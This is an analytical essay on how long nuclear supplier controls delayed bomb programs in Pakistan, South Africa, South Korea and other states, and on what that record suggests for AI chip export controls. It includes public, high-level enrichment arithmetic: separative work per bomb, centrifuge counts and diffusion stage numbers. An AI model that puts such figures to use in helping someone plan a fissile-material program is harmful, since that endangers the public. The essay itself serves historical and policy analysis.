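# How long nuclear supplier controls delayed weapons programs, and what the record says about AI chip controls

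## What a bomb program has to import and how suppliers restrict it

Since the 1970s, states that sell nuclear technology have withheld some nuclear materials, equipment or know-how from countries they suspect of wanting a bomb. The rules and diplomatic pressure they use to do this are called supplier controls. The rules mostly work through export licences, which a government grants or refuses to its own companies. The pressure is often a demarche, a formal diplomatic request to another government, here usually to stop a sale. Pakistan, Iraq, South Africa and Libya were all refused sales, but Pakistan and South Africa still built bombs.

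Analysts have long disagreed about how much the refusals delayed these buyers. McGoldrick's *Nuclear Trade Controls*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two camps. One focuses on a country's motives for wanting a bomb, and holds that sharing peaceful nuclear technology under conditions did more good than the secrecy the United States practised after Hiroshima. The other holds that the spread of the technology itself makes bombs more likely, and so wants suppliers to deny equipment and know-how. The dispute now also bears on computer chips. Since 2018 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, to keep American technology out of China's military. The nuclear record can help estimate whether such a refusal delays a buyer by two years or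 ten, provided the delays are measured properly.

### Two routes to fissile material

The explosive core of a nuclear weapon is made of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) call producing this material the most difficult step in building a weapon. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Weapon designers want the uranium-235 share above 90 percent. Practically no plutonium occurs in nature, so a program has to make it in a reactor.

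Apart from making the fissile material, the work of building a bomb is smaller in scale, and a program can do much of it while it waits for the material. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren writes that respectable estimates of the time needed to fabricate weapons, once the material is in hand, range from a month to a year. Those estimates are for Iran, which had a long head start, and a newcomer would need longer. Still, the plants that make the material take years to build and bring into operation, and they are the part of a program most likely to depend on foreign sellers, so suppliers have concentrated their controls on them.

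On the uranium route, a country enriches natural uranium until enough of it is uranium-235. A chemical plant first turns the uranium into a gas. The usual tool today for enriching it is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates isotopes, which are variants of one element that differ slightly in weight. Each centrifuge achieves very little, so an enrichment plant links hundreds or thousands of them. A country that cannot make all this at home looks abroad for a conversion plant to produce the gas, and for centrifuges, their components or their designs. It also needs ordinary industrial goods, namely high-strength steel, machine tools, and frequency inverters, which supply the centrifuge motors with the right electric current. Many firms in many countries sell these goods, mostly to customers with no interest in bombs.

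The plutonium route requires a reactor. While uranium fuel is in the reactor, some of its uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which a separate plant then extracts chemically from the used fuel in a step called reprocessing. The buyer needs fewer but larger items than for enrichment: a reactor, fuel for it, often heavy water or pure graphite so that the reactor can run on natural uranium, and a reprocessing plant. Holdren judges reprocessing to be more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. An order for a large reprocessing plant is also conspicuous, because few firms can build one and their governments know about the contract. Suppliers can therefore organise a refusal much more easily than they can for enrichment, where the buyer can split a plant into hundreds of unremarkable orders.

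Neither list includes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and cannot get from documents or purchased parts. Suppliers can withhold it by keeping their engineers at home. It takes time to acquire even when nobody withholds anything, which complicates every estimate of how long controls delayed a program.

### How many machines make one bomb a year

The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit, or SWU. The number of SWU a job needs depends on how much product the plant makes, how enriched that product is, and how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. Because the number does not depend on the type of machine, analysts can use it to compare plants of any kind.

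Holdren calculates that enriching natural uranium to 93 percent uranium-235 takes 202 SWU per kilogram of product, if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Holdren and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) both put the material for one relatively efficient weapon at about 25 kilograms, which would take roughly 5,000 SWU. With 20 kilograms, the lower end of Holdren's range, it would take about 4,000.

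The output of an early centrifuge is less certain. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) derived a figure of about 2.3 SWU per year for Iran's first machines, which descend from early European designs by way of Pakistan. It based this on a plant of 48,000 machines making 30,000 kilograms of 3.5-percent uranium a year. Holdren puts the same oldest generation at only 0.8 to 1 SWU. At 5,000 SWU per bomb, making one bomb a year takes about 2,200 machines by the first estimate and 5,000 to 6,300 by the second. Wood and colleagues estimate that some 5,900 early Pakistani-type machines, run in a simple and rather wasteful way, would yield about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, or about 3,700 machines for one bomb a year. A beginner's plant therefore needs several thousand machines to make one bomb a year, while a plant with the best modern commercial machines, at around 50 SWU each, needs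 about a hundred.

Supplier controls can delay a bomb program without stopping it. The same division gives the years needed per bomb, which equal 5,000 SWU divided by the product of working machines and SWU per machine per year. Two thousand machines at 2.3 SWU a year each need about 13 months. If a refused shipment of some component leaves half of them idle, each bomb takes 26 months, or 13 months longer, until the program finds the parts.

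The example also explains why suppliers worry about civilian enrichment plants. A large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year for its fuel by Holdren's figures, enough for nearly thirty bombs. Enriching uranium to 5 percent, the level for reactor fuel, takes 71 percent of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade. A supplier who sells a fuel plant has sold most of what the buyer needs to make weapons-grade uranium, and relies on inspectors to ensure the plant isn't used for weapons.

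### The rules and their dates

American efforts to block nuclear exports began before any of the treaties. In 1954 Brazilian officials tried to buy three small centrifuges from a firm in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation. Declassified files published by Burr (2015) show that the State Department considered the sale contrary to US interests and that the occupation's security board voted it down in November. Brazil got the machines a few years later, after West Germany had regained control of its exports. By 1960 a State Department expert regarded them as "slightly obsolete" and was not worried.

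Washington was worried about centrifuges, which were newer machines. In 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded in a report that a small hidden centrifuge plant would not be very hard to build. During 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed informally to classify their centrifuge research. British experts pointed out that enough information was already public for someone to build inefficient but adequate machines. John McCone, the commission's chairman, doubted that secrecy could hold but thought it "worth trying". The secrecy lasted about fifteen years, until Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands for the European enrichment consortium Urenco, copied the designs and took them to Pakistan.

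By that time the controls had a basis in law. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, allows its members to export fissile material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect the material involved. The treaty does not define that phrase, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what it covered. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they agreed on the substance in 1972, and the IAEA circulated the result on 3 September 1974. This was the first trigger list, so called because exporting any of the specifically nuclear items on it "triggers" inspection. Committee members also agreed to make buyers promise not to use the items for weapons,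 and to forbid re-export to any state that refused inspection. The committee's rules do not legally bind its members, which apply them through their own export laws.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven governments (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group brought in France, a major seller that had not joined the NPT. The NSG's first guidelines, with their own trigger list, date from 1978, according to the group's history, which the IAEA reissued as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

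The 1978 rules had two weaknesses that matter for the country cases. The list covered items made specially for nuclear use but left out dual-use items, which have both industrial and weapons uses, such as the inverters Pakistan was buying that year. The rules also did not require a buyer to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, so a government could accept inspection of an imported reactor and run a secret plant nearby.

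The group then did almost nothing for thirteen years. It revived after an NPT member was found to have bought dual-use goods that no list covered and used them to make items on the trigger list. The group's own history doesn't name the country, but it was clearly Iraq. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the NSG adopted a dual-use list and made inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities a condition for new sales of trigger-list items. Buyers refused by one government had been able to try another, so members also agreed to notify one another when they refused a dual-use sale, and to consult the government that had refused before approving the same sale.

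In 2004 the NSG added a "catch-all" rule, which gives governments a basis for stopping unlisted goods that may be intended for a weapons program. On 28 April that year the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540*, the only one of these measures that binds every state, whether or not it sells nuclear goods or has signed the NPT. It requires states to control exports, transit, trans-shipment, re-export and the financing of such trade, check the end user, and set criminal or civil penalties. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the exposure, in February 2004, of Khan's black market in centrifuge parts and designs.

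The NSG now has 48 member governments, each of which makes its own licensing decisions. The group amends its lists only by consensus, so a single member can hold up a change. SIPRI reports that Russia has been doing so.

Many buyers consider the whole system of supplier controls unfair. Article IV of the NPT gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment. Developing states argue that export controls breach that promise (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*). China, itself an NSG member, brought resolutions making this argument to the UN General Assembly in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and support grew each time. The United States replies that the right is conditional on a supplier's judgement of the buyer's intentions. The NSG says that its members have refused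 few NPT parties, and that nearly all refusals concerned states with nuclear programs closed to inspectors. If that is right, supplier controls have burdened a handful of governments heavily and most others little, so it makes sense to look for the delay in a few countries' histories.

### What counts as delay, and how to estimate it

Delay here means the gap between what happened and what would have happened with free supply. Only the actual date is on record. The other has to come out of an estimate, and each country case makes it in the same way:

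1. Name the item that suppliers blocked, and the date.
2. Find the substitute, and how long the program took to get it working.
3. Subtract the time the program needed anyway.
4. State a low and a high figure.

Suppose suppliers block a component, and the sources disagree on whether the program had a working substitute after four years or six. Suppose also that its engineers would still have needed two to three years to finish the plant with the original component. The estimated delay then ranges from one year (four minus three) to four years (six minus two). A range that wide is normal, and the low end of an honestly estimated range is often zero.

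Most of the argument is about the third step. Engineers waiting for a part may also be waiting for money, trained staff or a competent director, and they would have waited for those without controls too. Union Carbide's 1960 report, written before the controls were in force, gives a rough baseline. It estimated that producing bomb material or a bomb with centrifuges would take about 5 years for an advanced industrial state such as Sweden, 6.5 for an intermediate one such as Brazil or Israel, and 8 for a non-industrial one such as Egypt, which would also need an advanced country's help. If an intermediate country took ten years, bad management or a war may explain some of the extra three and a half better than the controls do. The estimates should be treated with caution because, as the report noted, there was no sign at the time that anyone had successfully run even two centrifuges connected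 together.

Adding up the delays on each blocked item can overstate the total, because a program can pursue several items at once and the same months would be counted twice. The method can also understate the effect of controls, because it covers only programs that went ahead. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions, which punish a state instead of withholding a particular good, look less effective than they are because of this kind of selection. The same could hold for supplier controls, since a government that looked at the obstacles and never started a program leaves no delay to measure and no case study.

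The last distinction is between delay to a route and delay to the first bomb. Delay to a route is how long controls set back one way of getting fissile material. Delay to the first bomb is how long they set back the first usable weapon, after any switch to the other route. A bomb needs a finished design and material from either route, so the first one is possible once the design is finished and the faster route has produced the material.

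A hypothetical country starts pursuing both enriched uranium and plutonium in year 0. In year 3 its supplier cancels a reprocessing plant, and the country has to build its own.

| Year in which each is ready | Free supply | Reprocessing plant blocked | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for one bomb | 6 | 18 | 12 years |
| Enriched uranium for one bomb | 9 | 9 | none |
| Weapon design | 5 | 5 | none |
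| First bomb | 6 | 9 | 3 years |

The cancellation delayed the plutonium program by twelve years and the first bomb by three. Small changes in the assumptions would change the second figure a lot. If the weapon design had not been ready until year 8, the cancellation would have delayed the first bomb by one year. If the country had started enrichment only after the cancellation and needed the same nine years, the bomb would have come in year 12, six years late.

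If suppliers also block centrifuge parts, enriched uranium comes in year 13 instead of year 9. That restriction alone would not have delayed the first bomb, because plutonium would still have been ready in year 6. Combined with the cancelled reprocessing plant, it delays the first bomb from year 9 to year 13 and increases the total delay from three years to seven.

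## The case that supplier controls bought years

People who defend supplier controls rarely expect them to stop a government that is determined to build a bomb. They expect the bomb to come later and cost more, and they think the delay is worth the trouble. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, took this view in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994). It concluded that controls cannot completely block the spread of weapons but can gain time for governments to try other measures. It thought controls were more likely to work against nuclear weapons than against chemical or biological ones, because fissile material is so hard to make, while the equipment for growing biological agents is common in the food and drug industries.

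### What a refusal does to the buyer

After a refusal, the buyer can look for a less careful supplier or try to make the item at home. The Office of Technology Assessment lists several problems with the first option. Finding an unscrupulous seller takes effort and money, and that seller may be able to smuggle out only a few pieces when the buyer needs thousands. Service engineers and spare parts are hard to get. The program may have to fall back on a more expensive way of making its material. Every illicit purchase also risks discovery, which can show exporting governments what the program is building and lead them to act against it. *Frustration and Delay*, a 2019 article by the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, treats frustration and delay as secondary effects of supply controls.

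A country that makes a controlled item itself has to learn by trial and error. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) gives the example of centrifuge rotors, which spin at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound. Inexperienced engineers often cannot keep them from crashing.

Suppose a program builds 1,000 centrifuges a year and wants 3,000 running at once. If 10 percent of the running machines break each year, it reaches 3,000 in about three and a half years. If poorer steel or bearings raise the breakage to 30 percent, it needs more than seven and a half years, because towards the end nine out of ten new machines only replace broken ones. At 35 percent it never reaches 3,000. Suppliers that refuse to sell the better steel or bearings would therefore delay this program by four years or more, even though it isn't missing any parts.

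Foreign help removes the same obstacles. A supplier can hand over a proven design for the buyer's engineers to copy, and it can send people who already have the tacit knowledge. According to Kroenig, when China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Suppliers with a strategic interest in the buyer have often charged little or nothing. Help can also advance a program before outside pressure takes effect. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, and by the time US intelligence understood how far the program had come, Washington had few ways left to stop it.

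### The conditions for a long delay

How long a supplier's refusal to sell delays a weapons program varies widely from country to country. The Office of Technology Assessment lists five factors that determine the delay: how sophisticated the weapon is, how industrialised the buyer is, how easily governments can control the goods, how well the exporting states cooperate, and how well each enforces its own rules.

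Pakistan and South Africa show how buyers adapted to supplier controls. Pakistan gave up producing plutonium when its foreign help ended, then enriched uranium using theft, smuggling and the black market. South Africa devised an enrichment method that needed fewer imports, though it also had secret foreign help. A refusal sets a buyer back less if its own industry can make what was refused.

Some products are harder to control than others, and computers were especially difficult. By 1993 the US Commerce and Defense departments agreed that controls began at an unrealistically low performance level. The 1994 study devotes an appendix to the problem.

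Few items come only from the United States, so cooperation with other suppliers matters more than any American rule. That cooperation takes a great deal of diplomacy (a 1981 US report counted some 300 demarches). In 1994 China still belonged to none of the main supplier groups. Enforcement varied even among members, and the study warned that the European single market could let goods leave through whichever country had the weakest controls. Even an incomplete group is useful, according to the study. Most governments and companies do not want to help a bomb program, so sharing information about suspicious buyers prevents some sales that would otherwise go through by accident.

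The study supports its claim about time with counterfactuals. It says one can easily imagine that, without controls, South Africa would have built dozens of weapons instead of six, and Iraq would have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. It adds that suppliers' refusals probably helped to slow Argentina and Brazil until both were ready to accept international rules. The South African example concerns the size of an arsenal, so it isn't evidence of a delay to the first bomb. The Iraqi example concerns timing, but the study doesn't estimate when the bomb would have come. It concedes that the delay is "probably impossible to quantify".

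They also assume, because they consider it logical, that controls deter some governments from starting a weapons program. The closest evidence is about sanctions. Miller finds that sanctions usually fail against existing programs but discourage other states from starting one.

### What happened to states that received help

Kroenig instead asks whether states that received nuclear help were more likely to get the bomb. The study covers every country in every year from 1945 to 2000. It counts only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. It excludes missiles, bombers, research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges. Each case needed at least two sources. Twelve states qualified as recipients: China, Israel,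 Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea.

Nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. To compare them with the rest, Kroenig uses a Cox proportional-hazards model. It estimates the risk that a state which has no bomb yet will get one at a given time:

risk = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...)

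Here h₀(t) is a baseline risk whose form the model does not specify. Each x is a trait of the country, such as its income, its industrial capacity or whether it ever received sensitive assistance, and each b measures how strongly the risk depends on that trait. If b for assistance is 2.093, a state that received it faces about 8.1 times (e^2.093) the risk of a similar state that did not, an increase of 711 percent.

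| States compared | Countries | Country-years | b for assistance | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 156 | 5,901 | 2.093 | 711% |
| States with weapons programs | 18 | 398 | 1.478 | 338% |
| Matched sample | 48 | 280 | 2.552 | about 1,180% |

(Kroenig gives "more than 1,200 percent" for the last row, slightly above what the printed coefficient implies.) Industrial capacity had an even larger effect than assistance, raising the risk about thirtyfold. This fits the 1994 study's point about the buyer's own skill.

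Ordinary civil help had no such effect. Kroenig found that countries that received help building research or power reactors seemed, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb, perhaps because they had accepted the NPT's terms. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, argues that studies of dangerous assistance have overshadowed the ways in which nuclear supply has supported nonproliferation. So the case for refusing sales is strongest for enrichment and reprocessing. Refusing to sell reactors as well could reduce suppliers' influence.

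### From a higher risk to a number of years

These figures do not by themselves show that help caused the bombs, because a government that badly wants a bomb will look harder for help and would be more likely than others to succeed even without it. To address this, Kroenig first compares only states that already had weapons programs, as the second row of the table shows. The effect falls by more than half but remains, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent range of roughly 1.1 to 17 times the risk. He then matches each observation of a state that had received help with the most similar observation of one that had not, judged by income, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. The effect grows under matching, and Kroenig concludes that the first estimate was, if anything, too low.

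Matching can balance only the variables in the data. Rivalry is measured as a yes or no, so a state in fear for its survival is coded the same as one with an old border quarrel. Kroenig found in companion research that suppliers tend to help states with which they share an enemy. A shared enemy gives the buyer a reason to want a bomb and the supplier a reason to help, and a yes-or-no variable can't fully separate the two. The bias may also run the other way. France helped Japan with reprocessing in 1971, presumably because few people expected a Japanese bomb. If suppliers mostly help buyers they trust, the recipients include many states with little interest in weapons, and the data understate how much help matters to a determined one.

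The small number of successes is a greater weakness. Removing any one of China, Israel and Pakistan from the data leaves the result intact, but removing any two makes it statistically insignificant. Kroenig finds this unsurprising, since only one assisted state with a bomb then remains. That is fair, but the result still depends on three national histories. Pakistan's first assistance dates from 1974, when France agreed to supply a reprocessing plant that it later refused to finish. Kroenig also cites Egypt as a state that lacked substantial help and never got a bomb, although his own list includes French reprocessing assistance to Egypt from 1980.

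The pace of a program also has domestic causes that the model omits. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, found that governments decided to speed up less often when civilian control over the military was weak, and more often when the nuclear agency was more independent. In Pakistan, Koch dates such decisions to 1975 and 1977, and the first highly enriched uranium to 1983. In 1989 Pakistan's leaders chose to slow down, partly because they thought they had enough to deter an attack. An outsider who saw only the slower pace could easily credit it to supplier controls.

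Even a perfectly measured increase in risk cannot be converted into years of delay without knowing a program's chance of success without help. Suppose that a state with a weapons program but no help has a constant 2 percent chance of success each year, so that it needs 50 years on average. Help that raises this chance by 338 percent, to about 4.4 times as high, cuts the average to about 11 years, so refusing the help delays the program by about 39 years. If the chance without help is 10 percent a year, the averages are 10 years and a little over 2, and refusal delays the program by about 8. The 338 percent figure also compares help with no help, whereas a refused buyer often finds another source, so the actual delay is likely to be shorter than in either example.

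### Whether the spread of bombs slowed after 1975

Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), argues that the effect of controls appears in the number of nuclear states over time. In her theory, suppliers compete for market share, buyers play them off against each other, and the great powers, or "thwarters", try to restrain sales. In an open market, a supplier that insists on inspections loses the contract to one that doesn't. The thwarters' best remedy is a cartel whose members all refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants and attach the same conditions to reactor sales. A cartel needs cooperation among the great powers, so it should be strongest when there is one great power, weaker when there are two, and weakest when there are several bitter rivals.

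India was a skilled buyer in the open market. In the 1950s it let Washington know what Moscow was offering, and let the British know what the French were offering. Canada and the United States agreed to supply a research reactor, with American heavy water. US analysts admitted that India might have bought the heavy water elsewhere if it had not wanted it so soon. India used the reactor and American-derived reprocessing technology to produce the plutonium for its 1974 test. It had refused to put its imported facilities under international inspection.

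Gheorghe counts ten states that acquired the bomb by 2014. Seven did so between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, after the superpowers had set up the NSG, and one later. That is one new nuclear state about every four years before the NSG and one every eight years during the rest of the Cold War. The difference is smaller if the count starts in 1953, since the market only formed in the early 1950s and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb by the end of 1952. Four states acquired it in the 22 years from 1953 to 1974, or one about every five and a half years. The slowdown remains, but the numbers are so small that one more bomb program would change the rate considerably.

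The article's other evidence is more persuasive. The number of governments seeking the bomb, or the ability to build one quickly, stopped growing soon after the NSG began and later declined. None of the governments that began such efforts in the later Cold War acquired a weapon. Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders in 1967 that his country would probably build nuclear weapons if it could. Gheorghe treats Iran and North Korea as exceptions that support the theory, because both got enrichment technology from Pakistan, a supplier outside the cartel. This is only partly convincing for North Korea, since its first test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor.

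Between 1974 and 1976 the United States stopped South Korea from getting a bomb that US intelligence analysts thought, in 1975, it could have within ten years. South Korea wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. The United States persuaded France to withdraw on condition that it was compensated, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Seoul dropped the French plant. Seoul began to give way in January 1976. Its scientists later tried enrichment in a laboratory but realised that they could not make enough material there, and the government ended the effort by 1981. With free supply, South Korea might have had a bomb by about 1985, but it still has none.

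Supplier controls were not the only cause of that. Washington also threatened to withhold finance for the reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade, so sanctions were also part of the case. Every argument from the timing of events in the mid-1970s has the same problem. In an ISSF review forum on Miller's book about American sanctions, one reviewer points out that the NSG appeared at the same time as the sanctions and that their effects are hard to separate. Bell et al. (2023) give American policy some credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons since 1945, but they mean a much wider set of tools, including persuasion, coercion and international institutions.

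In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary reviews the South Korean case and American efforts of the same decade in Iran, in Pakistan and over West Germany's sales to Brazil, and concludes that optimism about Washington's ability to dissuade such countries is misplaced. Washington had influence over both of South Korea's suppliers and over the loans for its power reactors. It rarely had that much influence elsewhere, so the South Korean outcome is a poor guide to what a refusal alone can achieve.

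## The case that management or spreading technology mattered more

Two scholars have argued, for different reasons, that supplier controls get too much credit for the slow spread of the bomb. The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks bombs are still hard to build, and that most recent programs failed or took decades because their governments ran them badly. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former science adviser at the State Department, thinks basic centrifuges are now so easy to build that refusing to sell parts cannot stop a competent state.

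### Hymans's count of bomb projects

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans lists 17 states that made a firm decision to build a bomb, leaving out those that only explored the option, such as Sweden and Switzerland. He measures each project from that decision to the first successful test, to the first usable weapons if the state never tested, or to the point when the state gave up. All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten begun since, three had succeeded when he wrote, in about seventeen years on average.

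| Country | Project began | Length in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | gave up |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | gave up |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | bomb |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | bomb |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | gave up |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | gave up |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | bomb |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | gave up |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 by 2011 | open |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | project ended |

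Most experts had expected nuclear weapons to become easier to build. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making a bomb. As late as 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear establishment, wrote that any determined, well-industrialised society could make one in under three years.

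The slowdown is probably real, but the seventeen-year average isn't typical, because it comes from only three programs, which took 18, 5 and 29 years. Without North Korea the average falls to 11.5 years, and without South Africa it rises to 23.5. Hymans counts North Korea's 29 years to 2009 because he judges its 2006 test a failure.

The success rate also depends on which projects are counted. Hymans took most of his list from a data set by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He removed Argentina, because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia and Syria. He left out Nazi Germany because he thinks it only dabbled, which helps to keep the record before 1970 perfect. He says other scholars' lists show the same trends.

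Three of the seven projects that had not produced a bomb are weak evidence about management. South Korea gave way to American pressure on its suppliers and finances, Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and Iran had not finished. Without these three, three of the seven remaining projects since 1970 succeeded, still far below the seven out of seven before 1970.

### Political interference as the cause

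Hymans attributes the slowdown to how governments treat their scientists. A bomb project needs many people to do meticulous work for years. He argues that they do it well when the state gives them ample resources, lets them control their own work and wins their commitment, most likely by appealing to national pride.

Whether leaders allow this depends on the state's institutions. Hymans borrows two types from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and habits discourage politicians from meddling in technical decisions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, few rules restrain the "big man" at the top. He can promote loyal people over competent ones, and the more he wants the bomb, the more likely he is to interfere. Most early projects were in developed countries of the first type and most later ones were in developing countries of the second, so projects got slower even as the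 science became more familiar.

China gives this theory its best support. Under Mao it was poor, isolated and in turmoil, yet it tested a bomb after nine years, three years ahead of its own schedule. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise above political reliability. The country's nuclear submarine project lacked this protection when Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, and it stalled while scientists went to work on pig farms. Hymans sees the main difference between the two projects as how much politics interfered with the scientists' work.

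He also tries to rule out other causes. Inexperience doesn't fit, because almost all the states that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years. The choice of fissile material doesn't fit either, because states have succeeded with both plutonium and enriched uranium. Wavering leaders didn't prevent success in France, which tested its first bomb in under six years even though several prime ministers tried to bury the decision to build one.

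Money is the most obvious alternative explanation, but Hymans's 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* offers two pieces of evidence against it. Iraq spent about a billion dollars during the 1980s without getting a bomb, and the states that failed had considerably higher average incomes per head when they started than the states that succeeded. The income comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Libya's oil wealth in 1970 probably raises the average for the failures, while China, India and Pakistan lower it for the successes. Income per head is also a poor measure of whether a country has machine shops and trained engineers, the industrial capacity that mattered so much in Kroenig's study.

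Hymans's argument about export bans matters most here. He accepts that inspections and controls could in principle have caused the slowdown, but he says everyone agrees they were feeble until the early 1990s, when projects had already been slowing down for two decades. The 1978 rules support him, since they left out dual-use items altogether. But his main example is that the IAEA and Western intelligence agencies did not know about Iraq's program until the 1991 war. That was a failure of detection, which doesn't show that export controls were weak, because suppliers can refuse to sell things that inspectors never see. Suppliers were also refusing important sales before the written rules were strong, including the French reprocessing plants that South Korea and Pakistan lost.

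Hymans also doubts the value of withholding training. From early in the Cold War, young Yugoslav scientists studied in leading Western laboratories, and many chose careers in the West. When President Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, the project lacked people he had counted on. If this happens often, a supplier that admits foreign students may slow a weapons program more than one that excludes them, though Khan is the best-known counterexample.

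### What the reviewers disputed

Hymans's critics mostly accepted that management matters but doubted that he had shown how much. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union was neopatrimonial and still finished the second-fastest project in history. The United States, which finished the fastest, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann also thinks it is hard to explain the American project's speed without its wartime urgency. He says Hymans's claim that his theory explains at least as much as export controls do may be true, but does not follow from his analysis.

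Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, thinks Hymans overlooks industrial weakness. He also asks why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons under the same government that failed to produce a nuclear bomb.

Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies but do not determine outcomes, and that states lie on a spectrum between his two types. That accounts for the Soviet and Chinese cases, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a fast project in a badly governed state can always be attributed to an exceptional manager like Nie. Hymans also called the capacity index "really very crude" and agreed with Fuhrmann that researchers still need to weigh bad management against other causes. On foreign training, Fuhrmann could think of no other case like Yugoslavia's, while Hymans cited statistical work by Alexander Montgomery that supports Hymans's view.

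### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programs

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. He examined 21 centrifuge programs, in twenty countries by the count in his abstract, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the study, he says that technology was once a barrier but slowly stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools improved and the machine stayed the same. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could arguably match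 those resources today.

The machine's history supports him. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises an earlier article by Kemp on why the United States gave up on centrifuges in 1944 and why they worked a decade later. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held as a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, and his colleagues made three changes. They let the rotor spin on the point of a needle, which almost eliminated friction. They used loose bearings with weak damping, so that the rotor could settle around its own centre of mass without vibrating. They drove it with electromagnetic fields, as in an ordinary electric motor.

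None of these changes needed special materials, and most of the engineering dated from around 1900. The Soviets released Zippe in 1956, and by 1958 he was demonstrating the centrifuge at the University of Virginia, in work that seems to have been unclassified. The agreement of 1960 and 1961 to classify centrifuge research came after Zippe had shown how the machine worked.

### From diffusion plants to centrifuge halls

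Until the centrifuge worked, the standard way to enrich uranium on a large scale was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 weigh 349 units rather than 352, so they get through faster by a factor of √(352/349), or 1.0043. Each stage passes on an enriched stream and returns a depleted one to an earlier stage, so in an efficient plant only about half of that gain carries forward. One stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most about 1.00215.

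Going from natural uranium to 93 percent means raising that ratio about 1,900-fold. The number of stages is:

stages = ln(1,900) / ln(1.00215) ≈ 3,500

An early centrifuge raises the ratio by perhaps 15 to 20 percent per stage, so the same formula gives only 40 to 55 stages. A diffusion plant needs thousands of stages, each with its own compressors, even to make one bomb, while the builder of a centrifuge plant can size it to the number of bombs wanted.

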